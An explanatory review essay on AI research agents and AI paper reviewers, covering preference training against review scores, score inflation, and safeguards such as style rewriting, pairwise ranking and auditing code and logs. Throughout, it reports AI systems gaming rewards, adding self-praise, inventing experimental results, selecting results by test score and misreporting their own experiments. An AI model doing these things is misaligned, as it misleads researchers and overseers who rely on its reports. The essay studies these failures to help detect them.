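For the training loop, they took the reference lists of 4,152 recent preprints and used a third of them, or about 1,384, in each round. Of the writer's three drafts per list, the highest-scoring one became the winner, *y<sub>w</sub>*, and the lowest-scoring one the loser, *y<sub>l</sub>*. Training then minimizes

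*L* = −E[log σ((β/|*y<sub>w</sub>*|) log π(*y<sub>w</sub>*|*x*) − (β/|*y<sub>l</sub>*|) log π(*y<sub>l</sub>*|*x*) − γ)] − λE[log π(*y<sub>w</sub>*|*x*)].

Here *x* is the reference list, π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the writer assigns to draft *y*, and |*y*| is the draft's length in tokens (words or parts of words). E is the average over all pairs, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets the scale, γ is the target for the winning draft's lead over the losing one, and λ is the weight of the last term.

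The first term is the SimPO (simple preference optimization) loss. It makes the winner more probable relative to the loser, and it divides each draft's log-probability by its length so that a long draft isn't penalized for having more tokens. The last term raises the winner's probability. Without it, the writer could reduce the loss by making both drafts less probable, as long as the loser's probability fell more. When Weng and colleagues removed this term, the 12-billion-parameter writer began to repeat itself, and its average score fell from 5.36 to 4.91.

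The objective uses only which draft scored higher, so a gap of 0.1 points, which could easily be noise, counts as much as a gap of two points. SimPO also omits the comparison with a frozen copy of the original model, which related methods use to limit how far training changes the model. This saves memory but removes one protection against overoptimization.

The updates may also have missed much of each paper. To save memory, Weng and colleagues cut the text off after 18,000 tokens for the smallest writer and 10,000 for the other two. The outlines and papers in Research-14k average 28,000 tokens. If the drafts were about as long, the larger writers were not directly trained on how they wrote their results.

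### Scores from the reviewer that supplied the reward

CycleReviewer also supplied the scores in the main evaluation.

| Papers | Average score | Accepted by CycleReviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers accepted at conferences | 5.69 | not reported |
| CycleResearcher, 72 billion parameters | 5.38 | 33.6% |
| CycleResearcher, 12 billion parameters | 5.36 | 35.1% |
| Human preprints | 5.24 | 29.6% |
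| CycleResearcher, 123 billion parameters | 5.15 | 24.3% |
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 0% |

Two of the writer models scored above human preprints when rated by CycleReviewer, the reviewer they had trained against. Neither the preprints nor The AI Scientist's papers had been optimized for CycleReviewer, and The AI Scientist's row covers only ten papers.

Preference training raised the smallest writer's average score by only 0.24 points, from 5.12 to 5.36. Most of its score came from imitating accepted papers. But the gain moved the writer from just below the preprints to just above them, so the claim that it outscored them depends on optimization against the same reviewer that gave the scores.

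In this experiment, selection raised the score about seven times as much as training did. When Weng and colleagues generated 100 papers and kept the best, the average score rose from 5.36 to 7.02, well above that of accepted human papers. The training was light, with only three drafts per reference list and one pass through the data in each round, so the result does not show what longer training would do.

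### What human readers thought of the papers

Three experts in language processing each scored ten papers by CycleResearcher and ten by The AI Scientist, using ICLR's guidelines and without seeing authors' names. The CycleResearcher papers came from best-of-100 selection. They averaged 4.8, compared with 3.6 for The AI Scientist's papers. ICLR's reviewers had given that year's submissions an average of 5.5, and accepted papers an average of 6.4.

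The three experts gave an average of 4.8 to papers selected by the method that had raised CycleReviewer's average to 7.02. The experts may have been stricter, but that probably does not explain the whole 2.2-point gap, because they scored The AI Scientist's papers only 0.7 points lower than CycleReviewer did. The selected papers led The AI Scientist's by 2.7 points in CycleReviewer's scores but by only 1.2 in the experts' scores. These comparisons are rough because the experts and CycleReviewer may not have scored the same papers.

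The results also don't show how much of the gap comes from training, because selection would produce a large gap by itself. Measuring the effect of training would have required expert scores for unselected drafts from before and after preference training.

The experts preferred CycleResearcher's papers, so its advantage was not just an artefact of the automated score. But they also rated its papers higher for soundness than The AI Scientist's (2.6 against 2.2 on a scale of 1 to 4), even though The AI Scientist runs its experiments and CycleResearcher had made up its results. Weng and colleagues had asked the experts to look for flaws in the experimental design. A good design can deserve a high rating even if nobody has run the experiment, but a paper's soundness also depends on its results being real.

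Weng and colleagues produced one paper with real experiments. The smallest writer model planned the experiments, a system using an OpenAI model wrote and ran the code, and the writer model then analysed the results. This cost about $20 and took six hours on one graphics processor. But training never used real results, so it didn't reward the writer model for reporting a modest true finding instead of an impressive invented one.

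### The check for reward hacking

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the writer could learn to exploit the reviewer, for example by focusing on superficial features of the writing or repeating patterns that score well. They attribute the risk to updating the writer while the reviewer stays the same, and plan to update the two together. That would help only if the reviewer received new information, because retraining it on the same ICLR reviews would not teach it what people think of the writer's latest papers.

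Weng and colleagues also tested for reward exploitation by training a second reviewer on the part of Review-5k that they had kept out of the first reviewer's training. The second reviewer gave CycleResearcher's papers an average score of 5.29 and accepted 28.7% of them, while the original reviewer gave them an average of 5.36 and accepted 31.1%. Weng and colleagues report the difference in average score as 0.14, but that is the difference between the lowest simulated scores. They conclude that CycleResearcher has learned genuine research skills and has not merely exploited the reward.

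This conclusion is too strong. Both reviewers started from the same base model and were trained on reviews from the same conference and year, so they probably share many errors. The second reviewer also didn't score the writer's papers from before preference training, so we can't tell how much of the 0.24 gain carried over to it. All of the gain carried over if it would have given those earlier papers about 5.05, and none did if it would have given them 5.29.

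### Longer texts that explain their own merits

Research on other kinds of writing shows more clearly what a model can learn from a flawed reward. Jia, Yang and colleagues (*Writing-Zero*, 2025) trained models at Alibaba mainly on Chinese creative writing. One version learned from a scalar reward model, which gives each text a single number, as CycleReviewer does. The other, Writing-Zero, learned from a model that sets out criteria, criticizes two texts and scores them against each other. Both started from the same base model, without first being fine-tuned on good examples.

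The version trained on the scalar reward often added an explanation of how well its text met the user's request, even when the text didn't meet it. Jia and colleagues measured the average length of the responses and of these explanations but did not state the unit.

| Model | Response length | Explanation length |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the scalar reward | 1,872 | 417 |
| Writing-Zero, trained on comparisons | 1,292 | 58 |
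| A model fine-tuned on examples only | 1,251 | 125 |

If the response length includes the explanation, self-justification made up about 22% of the text with the scalar reward and about 4% with comparisons. The two versions also used different training algorithms, so the type of reward may not be the only cause of the difference.

Some of the scalar-reward model's responses eventually became unreadable, but it still scored higher than any other model tested on WritingBench, a public benchmark with an automated judge. On the company's own test, it scored 2.83, compared with 3.84 for Writing-Zero. A high score from a second automated judge can therefore also result from reward hacking, which is another reason to be cautious about CycleResearcher's second reviewer.

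The scalar reward model was also better at predicting which text people preferred. On one set of creative writing, it was right 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the model that made comparisons. An operator who chooses the reviewer that agrees most with past conference decisions may therefore not get the one whose scores stay most reliable when a paper-writing model is trained on them.

Starting from a model already fine-tuned on good examples made the problem much smaller. Jia and colleagues trained such a model with each reward, and the two versions scored 3.69 and 3.93 on the company's test. In 166 human comparisons, the version trained on comparisons won 28, lost 18 and tied 120, so neither was clearly better. Weng and colleagues also fine-tuned their writer on real papers first, which may have prevented the worst of these failures.

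In a research paper, the equivalent of self-justification would be passages that praise the paper's novelty or list its contributions. An operator can measure these passages throughout training and should be suspicious if they grow while the experiments stay the same.

### Training on research plans

Reward and human judgments of quality can also rise together, at least for a while. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, which are much shorter than papers and report no results. They used a language model to extract research goals from published papers and, for each goal, ten requirements that a good plan should meet. The training set for machine learning had 6,872 goals.

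A frozen copy of the original model graded each plan. The grader had access to the requirements, which the planner did not, and checked each relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost. The reward was the share of requirements met without breaking a guideline. In early runs the plans became much longer, so Goel and colleagues penalized any plan over 750 words.

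Goel and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, grade plans during training, but didn't use its scores as a reward. The two graders' scores rose together until about step 120, when the training grader's kept rising and Claude's began to diverge. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the training grader's scores. On cost and effort, the training grader's scores improved while Claude's got worse. They used the model from step 100 for their main results.

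Twenty-five experts then compared the trained model's plans with the original model's for 100 machine learning goals, with three experts judging each pair. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of judgments, and the average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts usually found the new plans sounder but preferred them for feasibility only 36% of the time, which matches Claude's verdict on cost and effort.

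This is good evidence that training on an automated grader can produce work that people like better. The planner had no results to invent, and the requirements gave the grader information from the original paper that the planner lacked. The length limit and early stopping point probably helped too. However, Goel and colleagues consulted the experts only once, at the end, so nobody knows whether human ratings would have fallen or levelled off after step 120.

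There is even less evidence for full papers. A brief search found no 2026 study that trains a paper-writing model on review scores, and no published curve showing both reward and human judgment of full papers during training. CycleResearcher reports human scores for only one stage of one model, after selection.

### Training the reviewer itself

Several recent systems use reinforcement learning to train a reviewer, with no paper writer involved. The reviewer may then learn to exploit whatever measures the quality of its reviews.

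Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, partly rewarded a reviewer for giving a score close to the human average. This part of the reward is

*R* = exp(−(*s* − *ŝ*)²/2σ²),

where *s* is the average human score, *ŝ* is the model's score and σ is a constant that sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. When they used this reward without enough preparatory training, the model's scores collapsed to around 6. Many of the human averages lay between 5 and 6, so a middling score was a safe answer. If σ were 1, for example, a reviewer that always answered 5.5 would receive at least 88% of the maximum reward for any paper in that range. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained the model on example reviews first and gave papers with extreme scores more weight.

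Rewarding only the score also produced generic reviews, so a second reward was added for reviews that another language model preferred to a reference review. This encourages more useful comments but introduces another automated judge with its own biases.

*REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026) used no human scores. Most of its reward comes from automatic measures of how far a review covers things such as criticism, praise, methods and suggestions. Another part depends on whether the review agrees with a description of the paper's figures and an assessment of its novelty, both prepared in advance by language models.

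For figures and novelty, the model's reward is the share of relevant sentences in its review that agree with the prepared material, or zero if the review has no relevant sentences. A review with one safe sentence on the topic can therefore score as high as a thorough one. During training, the measure of criticism tended to fall when agreement about novelty rose. Taechoyotin and Acuna report that their system had the highest overall review quality of those they tested, but they measured quality with the same nine scores that had formed most of its reward. CycleResearcher's main evaluation has the same problem.

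Two other systems could make a reviewer more careful by changing how it reads a paper and develops its criticisms. *ProReviewer* (2026) trains a small model to open a paper section by section, search for passages and record its findings with references to specific equations or other elements. *PaperCritic* (2026) trains a model to make one point at a time, continuing from its own earlier points, which are sometimes imperfect.

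### Training a model to answer reviewers

Authors can also influence a score after the first reviews by writing a rebuttal. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write reviews and another, InternAdvocate, to answer them. Their data included about 185,000 reviews with author replies from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and they used 72,000 of these for training.

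InternAdvocate receives the paper and one review, searches a collection of computer science preprints and writes a point-by-point reply. Its reward has four parts: similarity in meaning to the authors' actual reply, correct format and length, a moderate number of searches, and accurate citations. If the reply cites even one paper that the search did not return, the model loses a point. InternReviewer's reward works the same way, but compares its output with a human review.

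The reward does not depend on whether a reviewer raises a score, and Su and colleagues left final ratings out of the data. InternAdvocate therefore learns to answer as authors do, which may or may not be persuasive. Authors often report new experiments in a rebuttal, so a model trained to imitate them could learn to report experiments that nobody has run. The reward checks citations against the search records but does not check claims about results.

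Su and colleagues also asked people to compare the models' texts with human-written ones, which allows a rough comparison of reward and human preference before and after training. The rewards below are sums of the averages they report for each part.

| Task | Reward before | Reward after | Preferred to human text before | Preferred to human text after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.05 | 3.97 | 80% | 85% |
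| Rebuttals | 0.87 | 3.95 | 70% | 80% |

The reward rose a great deal, but human preference rose only slightly. For reviews, about 3.4 of the 3.9 points came from following the citation rules. Real references are valuable, but people comparing two reviews may not check them. The preference figures are also uncertain. They are all multiples of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 comparisons per model, in which case a single comparison would account for the improvement in reviews.

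Su and colleagues propose training reviewer and author models against each other in future work and using the reviewer as a quality signal for research agents. If the author model's reward included the reviewer's revised score, the model could learn to raise that score without improving the paper, for example by promising changes or describing experiments it had not run. It would gain less from these tactics if any increase in score depended on logs and results from new experiments.

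## Comparing AI review scores with human verdicts on AI-written papers

Human scores are a better check on an agent's papers than scores from an automated reviewer that helped produce those papers, but developers seldom collect human scores. Published comparisons of human and AI scores also differ in who chose the papers, who reviewed them and what scale the reviewers used.

### Three papers at a workshop

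The best-known human test of agent-written papers took place at I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an ICLR 2025 workshop on interesting negative results in deep learning. With the organizers' consent, Lu and colleagues submitted three papers written by the later version of The AI Scientist. The reviewers knew that AI had written some of the 43 papers under review, but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the organizers said they would very probably have accepted it. The other two papers fell short of the threshold. The team had decided beforehand to withdraw all three whatever the outcome.

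Sakana AI points out that the successful paper scored higher than 55% of the human-authored ones. But the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. Three average submissions would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and only a 22% chance of no more than one. One acceptance out of three is therefore compatible with papers of average quality for this workshop, but more likely if the papers were somewhat weaker. The team's own researchers judged that one of the three papers met the workshop's standard and that none met that of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions that year.

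People also filtered the system's output at every stage and chose which papers to submit. They picked papers whose ideas suited the workshop, whose code implemented the idea and ran without errors, and whose formatting was correct. Checking the code removed papers that implemented the main idea incorrectly, which is one of the system's common failures. In the preprint, Lu and colleagues credit three team members with reading many generated papers to make the selection. They argue that without the filtering, the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a greater total cost. That is true, but it doesn't show how often the system writes an acceptable paper. Estimating that would require human verdicts on a random sample of its output.

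### Why papers by newer models score higher

In the same article, Lu and colleagues interpret the rise in review scores with newer models as a rise in quality. Their fitted line has an R² of 0.517, so a model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores.

The rise is probably not due to chance, but the reported p-value of less than 0.00001 overstates the evidence. The plot has 13 points, each an average of three or six papers, and an R² of 0.517 across 13 points would give a p-value of about 0.006. The reported value presumably comes from treating each paper as a separate observation. Papers by the same model resemble one another, so the evidence is closer to 13 observations than to several dozen.

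The system's own reviewer assigns the scores. Under the simple score model used earlier, better science, better prose or a mixture of the two could produce the same line.

The article attributes the trend to changing the system's "core model", but the newer version normally uses separate models for ideas, code and the final text. The article refers to this plot when it discusses which model writes the code, so the coding model may have been the only one that changed. If so, and one fixed model wrote all the text, better prose would explain little of the rise among the newer version's papers. The line also pools both versions of the system, so if the newest models ran only in the newer version, part of the rise may come from the redesign.

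An operator could test how much the experiments and the writing each contribute to a paper's review score. An old and a new model would each run experiments, and then each would write up both sets of records, which gives four groups of papers. Comparing the scores of papers by the same writer shows the effect of the experiments, and comparing the scores of papers based on the same records shows the effect of the writing. The system already keeps its notes and results, so this test needs few new experiments.

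Someone would still have to check the records against the code, because a faulty experiment can produce an impressive number that raises the reviewer's score. Blind human scores for papers by the oldest and newest models would test the claim about quality more directly.

### When people and machines score the same system

One of the clearest gaps between AI and human scores comes from Agent Laboratory, a research agent that carries out an idea supplied by a person. In *Agent Laboratory*, Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025) had the agent write 15 papers without further help, one for each combination of five research questions and three OpenAI models. Ten doctoral students reviewed three papers each and gave an average score of 3.8 out of 10. The AI reviewer's average was 6.1, slightly above the 5.85 average for papers accepted at NeurIPS 2024. The 2.3-point gap is too large to be chance,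 even with only 30 human reviews.

The AI reviewer was adapted from the one built for The AI Scientist in 2024, and Agent Laboratory also used its scores while writing the papers. The gap therefore reflects both the reviewer's usual leniency and the effects of optimizing for its scores. Schmidgall and colleagues noticed that their papers scored higher than The AI Scientist's, although they found their own less satisfying and the figures worse. On the form's four-point scales, the largest disagreement was over clarity, which the AI reviewer rated 3.6 and the students rated 2.4.

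FARS, a research agent built by the company Analemma, provides a much larger sample. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a 417-hour run in which the agent wrote 166 papers at about $1,120 each. They kept weak papers and negative results in the published set. According to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), the papers came with reviews from PaperReview.ai, the website of the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. That reviewer gave 165 of the papers an average score of 5.00.

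Analemma also recruited volunteers, 55 of whom wrote 282 usable reviews of 140 papers. The average paper scored 3.23, and nobody gave any paper more than 6, the acceptance threshold. The volunteers had to check each manuscript against the paper's code, logs and raw output, so their scores reflect evidence that the AI reviewer did not have. They reported integrity problems in 47 reviews, only one of which gave the paper a 6.

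The panel was not fully independent, because two of the system's authors are also listed as reviewers and volunteers disclosed using a language model for 74.5% of the reviews, mostly to polish the text or summarize. Reviewers were also instructed not to penalize short papers and to treat a well-tested negative result as a real contribution, which favored FARS. If these features affected the human scores, they probably raised them, so they are unlikely to explain why the scores were low.

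The AI reviewer appears stricter than the human reviewers at the threshold score of 6. It gave at least a 6 to 1.8% of the papers, while 11.4% averaged at least 6 with human reviewers. But 14 of the 16 papers with that human average had only one human review. Because no human reviewer gave more than a 6, a paper with several reviews could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6. Two of the 95 papers with multiple human reviews (2.1%) averaged 6. The AI reviewer therefore inflated the average score by about 1.8 points without rating many more papers at or above the threshold.

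In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts instead of scores. Three general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, each wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science. The Stanford reviewer gave the 117 papers an average score of 4.87. Two of the researchers then examined each paper with its code, results and AI reviews, and the team concluded that none was good enough for a leading venue. The examination was not blind and focused more on integrity than novelty, but the conclusion agrees with the survey by Kong and colleagues, who found that fully automated systems do not yet consistently meet the standards of major venues.

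The table puts these results beside CycleResearcher's and adds a sample of human papers for comparison.

| Papers | Number | AI score | Human verdict | Scale | Who chose the papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, workshop | 3 | 2.40 on average | 6.33 for the best; two below the bar | Both up to 10; different standards | The developers |
| Agent Laboratory | 15 | 6.1 | 3.8 | NeurIPS form, up to 10 | Nobody; all 15 |
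| CycleResearcher | 10 read by people | 7.02 | 4.8 | 1–10 | Its own AI reviewer; best of 100 |
| FARS | 165 by AI, 140 by people | 5.00 | 3.23 | 0–10; people in steps of 2 | Volunteers chose which to review |
| Three coding agents | 117 | 4.87 | None fit for a leading venue | AI 0–10; people gave no score | Nobody; all 117 |
| Human ICLR 2025 papers | 200 | 5.42 | 5.51 | Both up to 10 | Researchers; half accepted, half rejected |

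The AI score in the first row comes from Tang and colleagues, who ran the Stanford reviewer on three papers by the later version of The AI Scientist. These are probably the workshop submissions. If so, and if each of the other two scored at least 1, the AI reviewer gave at most 5.2 to the paper that human reviewers gave 6.33. It may have scored the paper lower because it follows the standards of the main conference.

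### Leniency towards agents or towards everyone

An AI reviewer that gives an agent's papers high scores may also be lenient with human papers, so the high scores don't show that it is especially easy for agents to fool. In Baumann and colleagues' sample, GPT-5.1 scored human submissions about three points higher than human reviewers did, a larger gap than the one for Agent Laboratory's papers.

The human papers in the table allow a fairer test of the Stanford reviewer, which Zhang and colleagues ran on 100 accepted and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2025. Weighted to match the conference's 32% acceptance rate, the AI scores average 5.42 and the human scores about 5.51. The reviewer was therefore not generous to human papers overall, but it scored FARS's papers 1.77 points higher than people did, which looks like a bias in favour of papers written by agents.

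However, the AI reviewer also distinguished poorly between accepted and rejected human-written papers. It gave them average scores of 5.59 and 5.34, while human reviewers gave them 6.54 and 5.02. If the AI scores are roughly normally distributed, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one about 60% of the time, compared with the 75% that Jiang and Ng reported.

A line through the two pairs of averages rises by only 0.16 AI points for each human point. Extended to a human score of 3.23, it gives an AI score of about 5.05, almost exactly what FARS received. The whole gap could therefore arise because the AI reviewer's scores vary little with paper quality, even if the reviewer doesn't favor agents' writing.

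Extending a line that far beyond two points is risky. The Stanford reviewer also gave an average of only 2.29 to 71 papers by the first version of The AI Scientist. The FARS volunteers used a different scale from ICLR 2025's reviewers and had access to the logs. A better test would have the same people and the same AI reviewer score a mixture of human and agent papers without knowing who wrote which. If the AI reviewer still scored agent papers higher than human papers that people had rated equally, the extra points would be specific to agents.

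Three systems are also too few to show how much optimizing for an AI reviewer's scores widens the gap between AI and human scores. The gap is 2.3 points for Agent Laboratory and 2.2 for CycleResearcher, which both used an AI reviewer's scores to produce their papers, and 1.8 for FARS, whose published design does not include the Stanford reviewer. Optimization would produce this pattern, but so could the fact that each system's papers were scored by different human reviewers and a different AI reviewer.

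Scores can vary widely depending on which AI reviewer is used. According to *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026), three AI systems wrote 830 reviews of 315 papers at Agents4Science. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score was nearly two points above GPT-5's. This gap is between AI reviewers, so it cannot be added to the table as a measure of inflation. But a developer who reported only Gemini's scores would make the conference look much better than one who reported only GPT-5's.

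### Using the scores to rank systems

Developers also use AI scores to claim that one system is better than another, or better than people. AI Agent Research Hub's *How Claude Code AI Agents Generated 100 Research Papers in 10 Days* reports that FARS's first 100 papers averaged 5.05 with the Stanford reviewer, compared with 4.21 for human submissions. The 4.21 is close to the average human score of 4.3 that other studies report for ICLR 2026 papers, so it probably came from human reviewers. That would mean the comparison is between AI scores for FARS's papers and human scores for human papers. When the Stanford reviewer scored both, the human papers scored higher, 5.42 to 5.00.

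Tang and colleagues make a fairer comparison by also running the Stanford reviewer on papers from earlier systems. FARS has the highest average score at 5.00, followed by DeepScientist at 4.13, ScientistOne at 4.00, AutoResearchClaw at 3.19, CycleResearcher at 2.78, and the two versions of The AI Scientist at 2.40 and 2.29. Some of these averages cover only three papers, and the systems worked on different problems, but later systems still tend to score higher. Lu and colleagues did not build this reviewer, so the result gives some support to the trend they reported, though it does not show whether the science or the prose improved.

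Tang and colleagues also find it reassuring that FARS's human score of 3.23 exceeds the AI scores of most other systems. This again compares a human score with AI scores, because their volunteers reviewed only FARS's papers. In CycleResearcher's evaluation, experts scored both its selected papers and The AI Scientist's above 3.23, so FARS would rank last of the three by published human scores. That ranking is no more reliable, because the experts did not check the papers against code and logs as the FARS volunteers did. Human scores from separate studies therefore cannot confirm the AI ranking.

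Even with one reviewer and one set of topics, the agent with the higher average score can write the less accurate papers. The Stanford reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 and Codex's 4.93. Zhang and colleagues then had all three coding agents review every paper with access to its code and results. The averages fell to about 4.60 and 4.51, nearly eliminating Claude Code's lead. When the researchers checked by hand, 31% of Claude Code's papers did not match their own code or results, compared with 5% of Codex's.

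The agents that reviewed the papers had also written them, so their scores may have their own biases. But the hand-checked mismatches do not depend on those scores. Leniency toward all papers cancels out when an operator compares two systems, but a difference in how often the systems misreport their experiments does not. Kimi Code had mismatches in 77% of its papers and scored lowest with both kinds of review, so the Stanford reviewer did not simply reward misreporting.

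Zhang and colleagues also read the Stanford reviews and labelled each as favouring acceptance or rejection, because the tool gives no explicit decision. The reviews favoured acceptance for 76% of the accepted human papers, 52% of the rejected ones and 41% of Claude Code's. Yet Claude Code's papers had a slightly higher average score than the rejected human papers, so their written reviews were less favourable than their scores suggested.

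## Making the review score harder to game

AI reviewers overrate agents' papers for several reasons, and no single safeguard addresses all of them. After screening a paper for hidden text and choosing reviewer models from more than one family, an operator can next consider the text those models read.

### Rewriting every paper in one plain style

Better wording can raise a paper's score, so an operator can have a separate model rewrite every paper in the same plain style before review. In the simple score model used earlier, polish is then about equal for all papers and cancels out when the operator compares their scores.

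*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a study of how language models judge research ideas, defines a measure that can show whether this works:

Δ = *J*(*I*′, *K*) − *J*(*I*, *K*),

where *J* is the judge's score, *I* is an idea, *I*′ is the same idea in a different style, and *K* is the background information the judge receives. If a reviewer ignores style, Δ averages about zero. An operator can measure the average Δ with and without the rewriting step.

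The few published results on rewriting text before it is judged are mixed. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes paraphrasing papers before review as a partial defence against manipulated wording. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), which studied judges of general answers, found that removing style lowered the scores of manipulated answers but also those of good, unmanipulated ones. An operator who rewrites papers before review therefore needs to reset any acceptance threshold using human-written papers rewritten the same way.

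A plain style also does not help a reviewer that misjudges the reasoning. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) rewrote 72 student solutions in a standard format after an AI judge had misgraded each by at least two points. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them. Because the study chose the worst cases, some grades would probably have improved by chance, so the rewriting may not have caused all of the improvement.

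Rewriting a paper before review takes little compute, but the rewriter may add results, drop a necessary qualification or fix a contradiction that the reviewer should see. A program can check that the rewrite keeps every number, and the integrity checks should use the original paper. An agent could still game the score by making bolder claims, because a faithful rewrite has to keep them.

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes a stricter version for conferences, in which the venue runs the authors' code and uses it to generate the text that reviewers read. Authors can change the code, its documentation and a list of claims, but not the generated text. The operator of a research agent could adopt the same rule. This would leave little room for persuasive prose, but misleading code could still produce misleading text.

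### Comparing papers in pairs

Many AI reviewers give nearly every paper a 6 or 7, so their scores are a poor basis for choosing between papers. An operator can instead ask the reviewer which of two papers is better and build a ranking from many such comparisons.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, did this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each paper *i* a quality value β*<sub>i</sub>* and assumes that

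Pr(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(β*<sub>i</sub>* − β*<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>).

They fitted a value for each paper to best explain the comparisons, then accepted the papers with the highest values. On 7,158 ICLR 2024 submissions, the papers accepted using GPT-4o mini's ranking averaged 20.0 citations, compared with 19.4 for the conference's own choices, 11.4 for papers chosen by the same model's scores, and 8.6 for a random choice. The ranking needed about 100,000 comparisons, with each paper appearing in about 28 on average.

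These results are less impressive as evidence of good judgment. Citations depend partly on how popular a topic is, and the ranking favoured less novel topics and prestigious institutions. The ranking accepted 12% of papers on learning theory, while people accepted 50%. It also accepted only 41% of the papers that people had accepted, compared with 31% for a random selection of the same size. Zhang and colleagues consider this roughly on par with the agreement between the two NeurIPS committees, but by their figure the second committee accepted 48% of the papers the first had accepted, compared with about a quarter by chance.

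Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, suggest a cheaper way to get the same benefit. They had GPT-4o mini assess 232 ICLR 2025 papers from their abstracts, both by direct scoring and by pairwise comparison with chess-style Elo ratings. The two methods ranked papers about equally well, correlating with human scores at 0.42 and 0.41. But with a threshold of 6, direct scoring rejected only 4.3% of the papers that people had scored below 6, while the Elo ratings rejected 66.4%.

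The difference came from where the scores lay on the scale. When Huang and Zhou repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions and moved each method's threshold to reject the same share of papers as people did, direct scoring did slightly better. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.112 for direct scoring and 0.079 for Elo. Direct scoring also needed fewer model calls, three per paper compared with 12.5 for Elo. Neither method is good enough to decide on papers, since rejecting every submission would have been right more often. But an operator whose reviewer scores everything too high should try moving the threshold before switching to Elo.

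Pairwise comparisons may also be easier to game than separate scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers and made the losing answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Averaged over four open models, this changed the judge's preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons but only 9% of comparisons based on separate scores. When two answers were equally good, the judges called a tie in at most 7.3% of pairwise comparisons, even though ties were allowed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two GPT models also picked winners between answers whose average scores barely differed. A judge may decide on tone when two answers don't differ in any important way.

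Neither study used research papers, and AI reviewers that score papers one at a time also respond to tone. Still, an operator who uses comparisons should put the papers into one style first, show the reviewer each pair in both orders, and count a win only if the same paper wins both times.

Comparisons may be more useful for training a reviewer. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) argues that models trained on absolute scores tend to learn superficial patterns, and proposes training them to compare papers instead. This fits Writing-Zero's result that a reward based on comparisons produced much less self-praise than one based on single scores.

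Ranking an agent's papers only against each other cannot show whether they are getting better, because one of them always comes first. Including human papers with known accept or reject decisions helps, although an agent that is repeatedly compared with the same papers could learn what ranks above them. One paper will also rank higher when both have made-up results, so the operator needs a separate check on whether the results are real.

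### Giving the reviewer literature, code and logs

Shah's advice that developers submit an agent's code and logs comes from a test in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) collected projects by Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 cases, half of which had the fault. An auditing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for the fault using either the project's paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

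| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False positive rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Leaking test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misusing a metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did no better than guessing. Adding the logs and code raised its overall F1 score from 0.48 to 0.75. The comparison does not separate the effect of the logs from that of the code, and a newer model might do better with either.

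The last fault in the table shows why a reviewer needs more than the manuscript. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist five candidate experiments to choose from and reversed their test results, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The system chose that candidate in 49% of trials, but never when the test results agreed with the training and validation results. A reviewer can't detect this from a paper that reports only the chosen experiment, but the logs list all five candidates.

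Some of the faults may have been unusually easy to find. Leakage and metric misuse were rare in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand, and detection improved most for leakage. The researchers also told the auditor which fault to look for each time.

Running the code provides further evidence, but a report can misdescribe code that reproduces its numbers. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, examined 188 projects by research agents and could audit only 96, mostly because data or model files were missing. The code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 of the 96, but eight of those 33 reports misdescribed what the code did. In another case, a report credited an improvement to one statistical technique when the code used a different one. Their auditing system, ReAgent, therefore reads the code as well as running it, and caught seven of the eight.

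ReAgent reached the right verdict on both the code and the reproduced results for 70.8% of projects, twice as often as Codex, a general coding agent running on the same model. Going by the published figures, it also wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 projects whose code matched their reports.

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that also searches the literature. It splits a paper into claims, checks each against related work, derivations and code, and runs experiments where it can. A run counts as evidence only if it uses the same dataset, metric and model as the claim. For one paper on generating city scenes from text, it requested a "university campus" and an "industrial district". The paper's program passed the same description to the part that draws the scene both times, which cast doubt on the claim that the text controlled the result.

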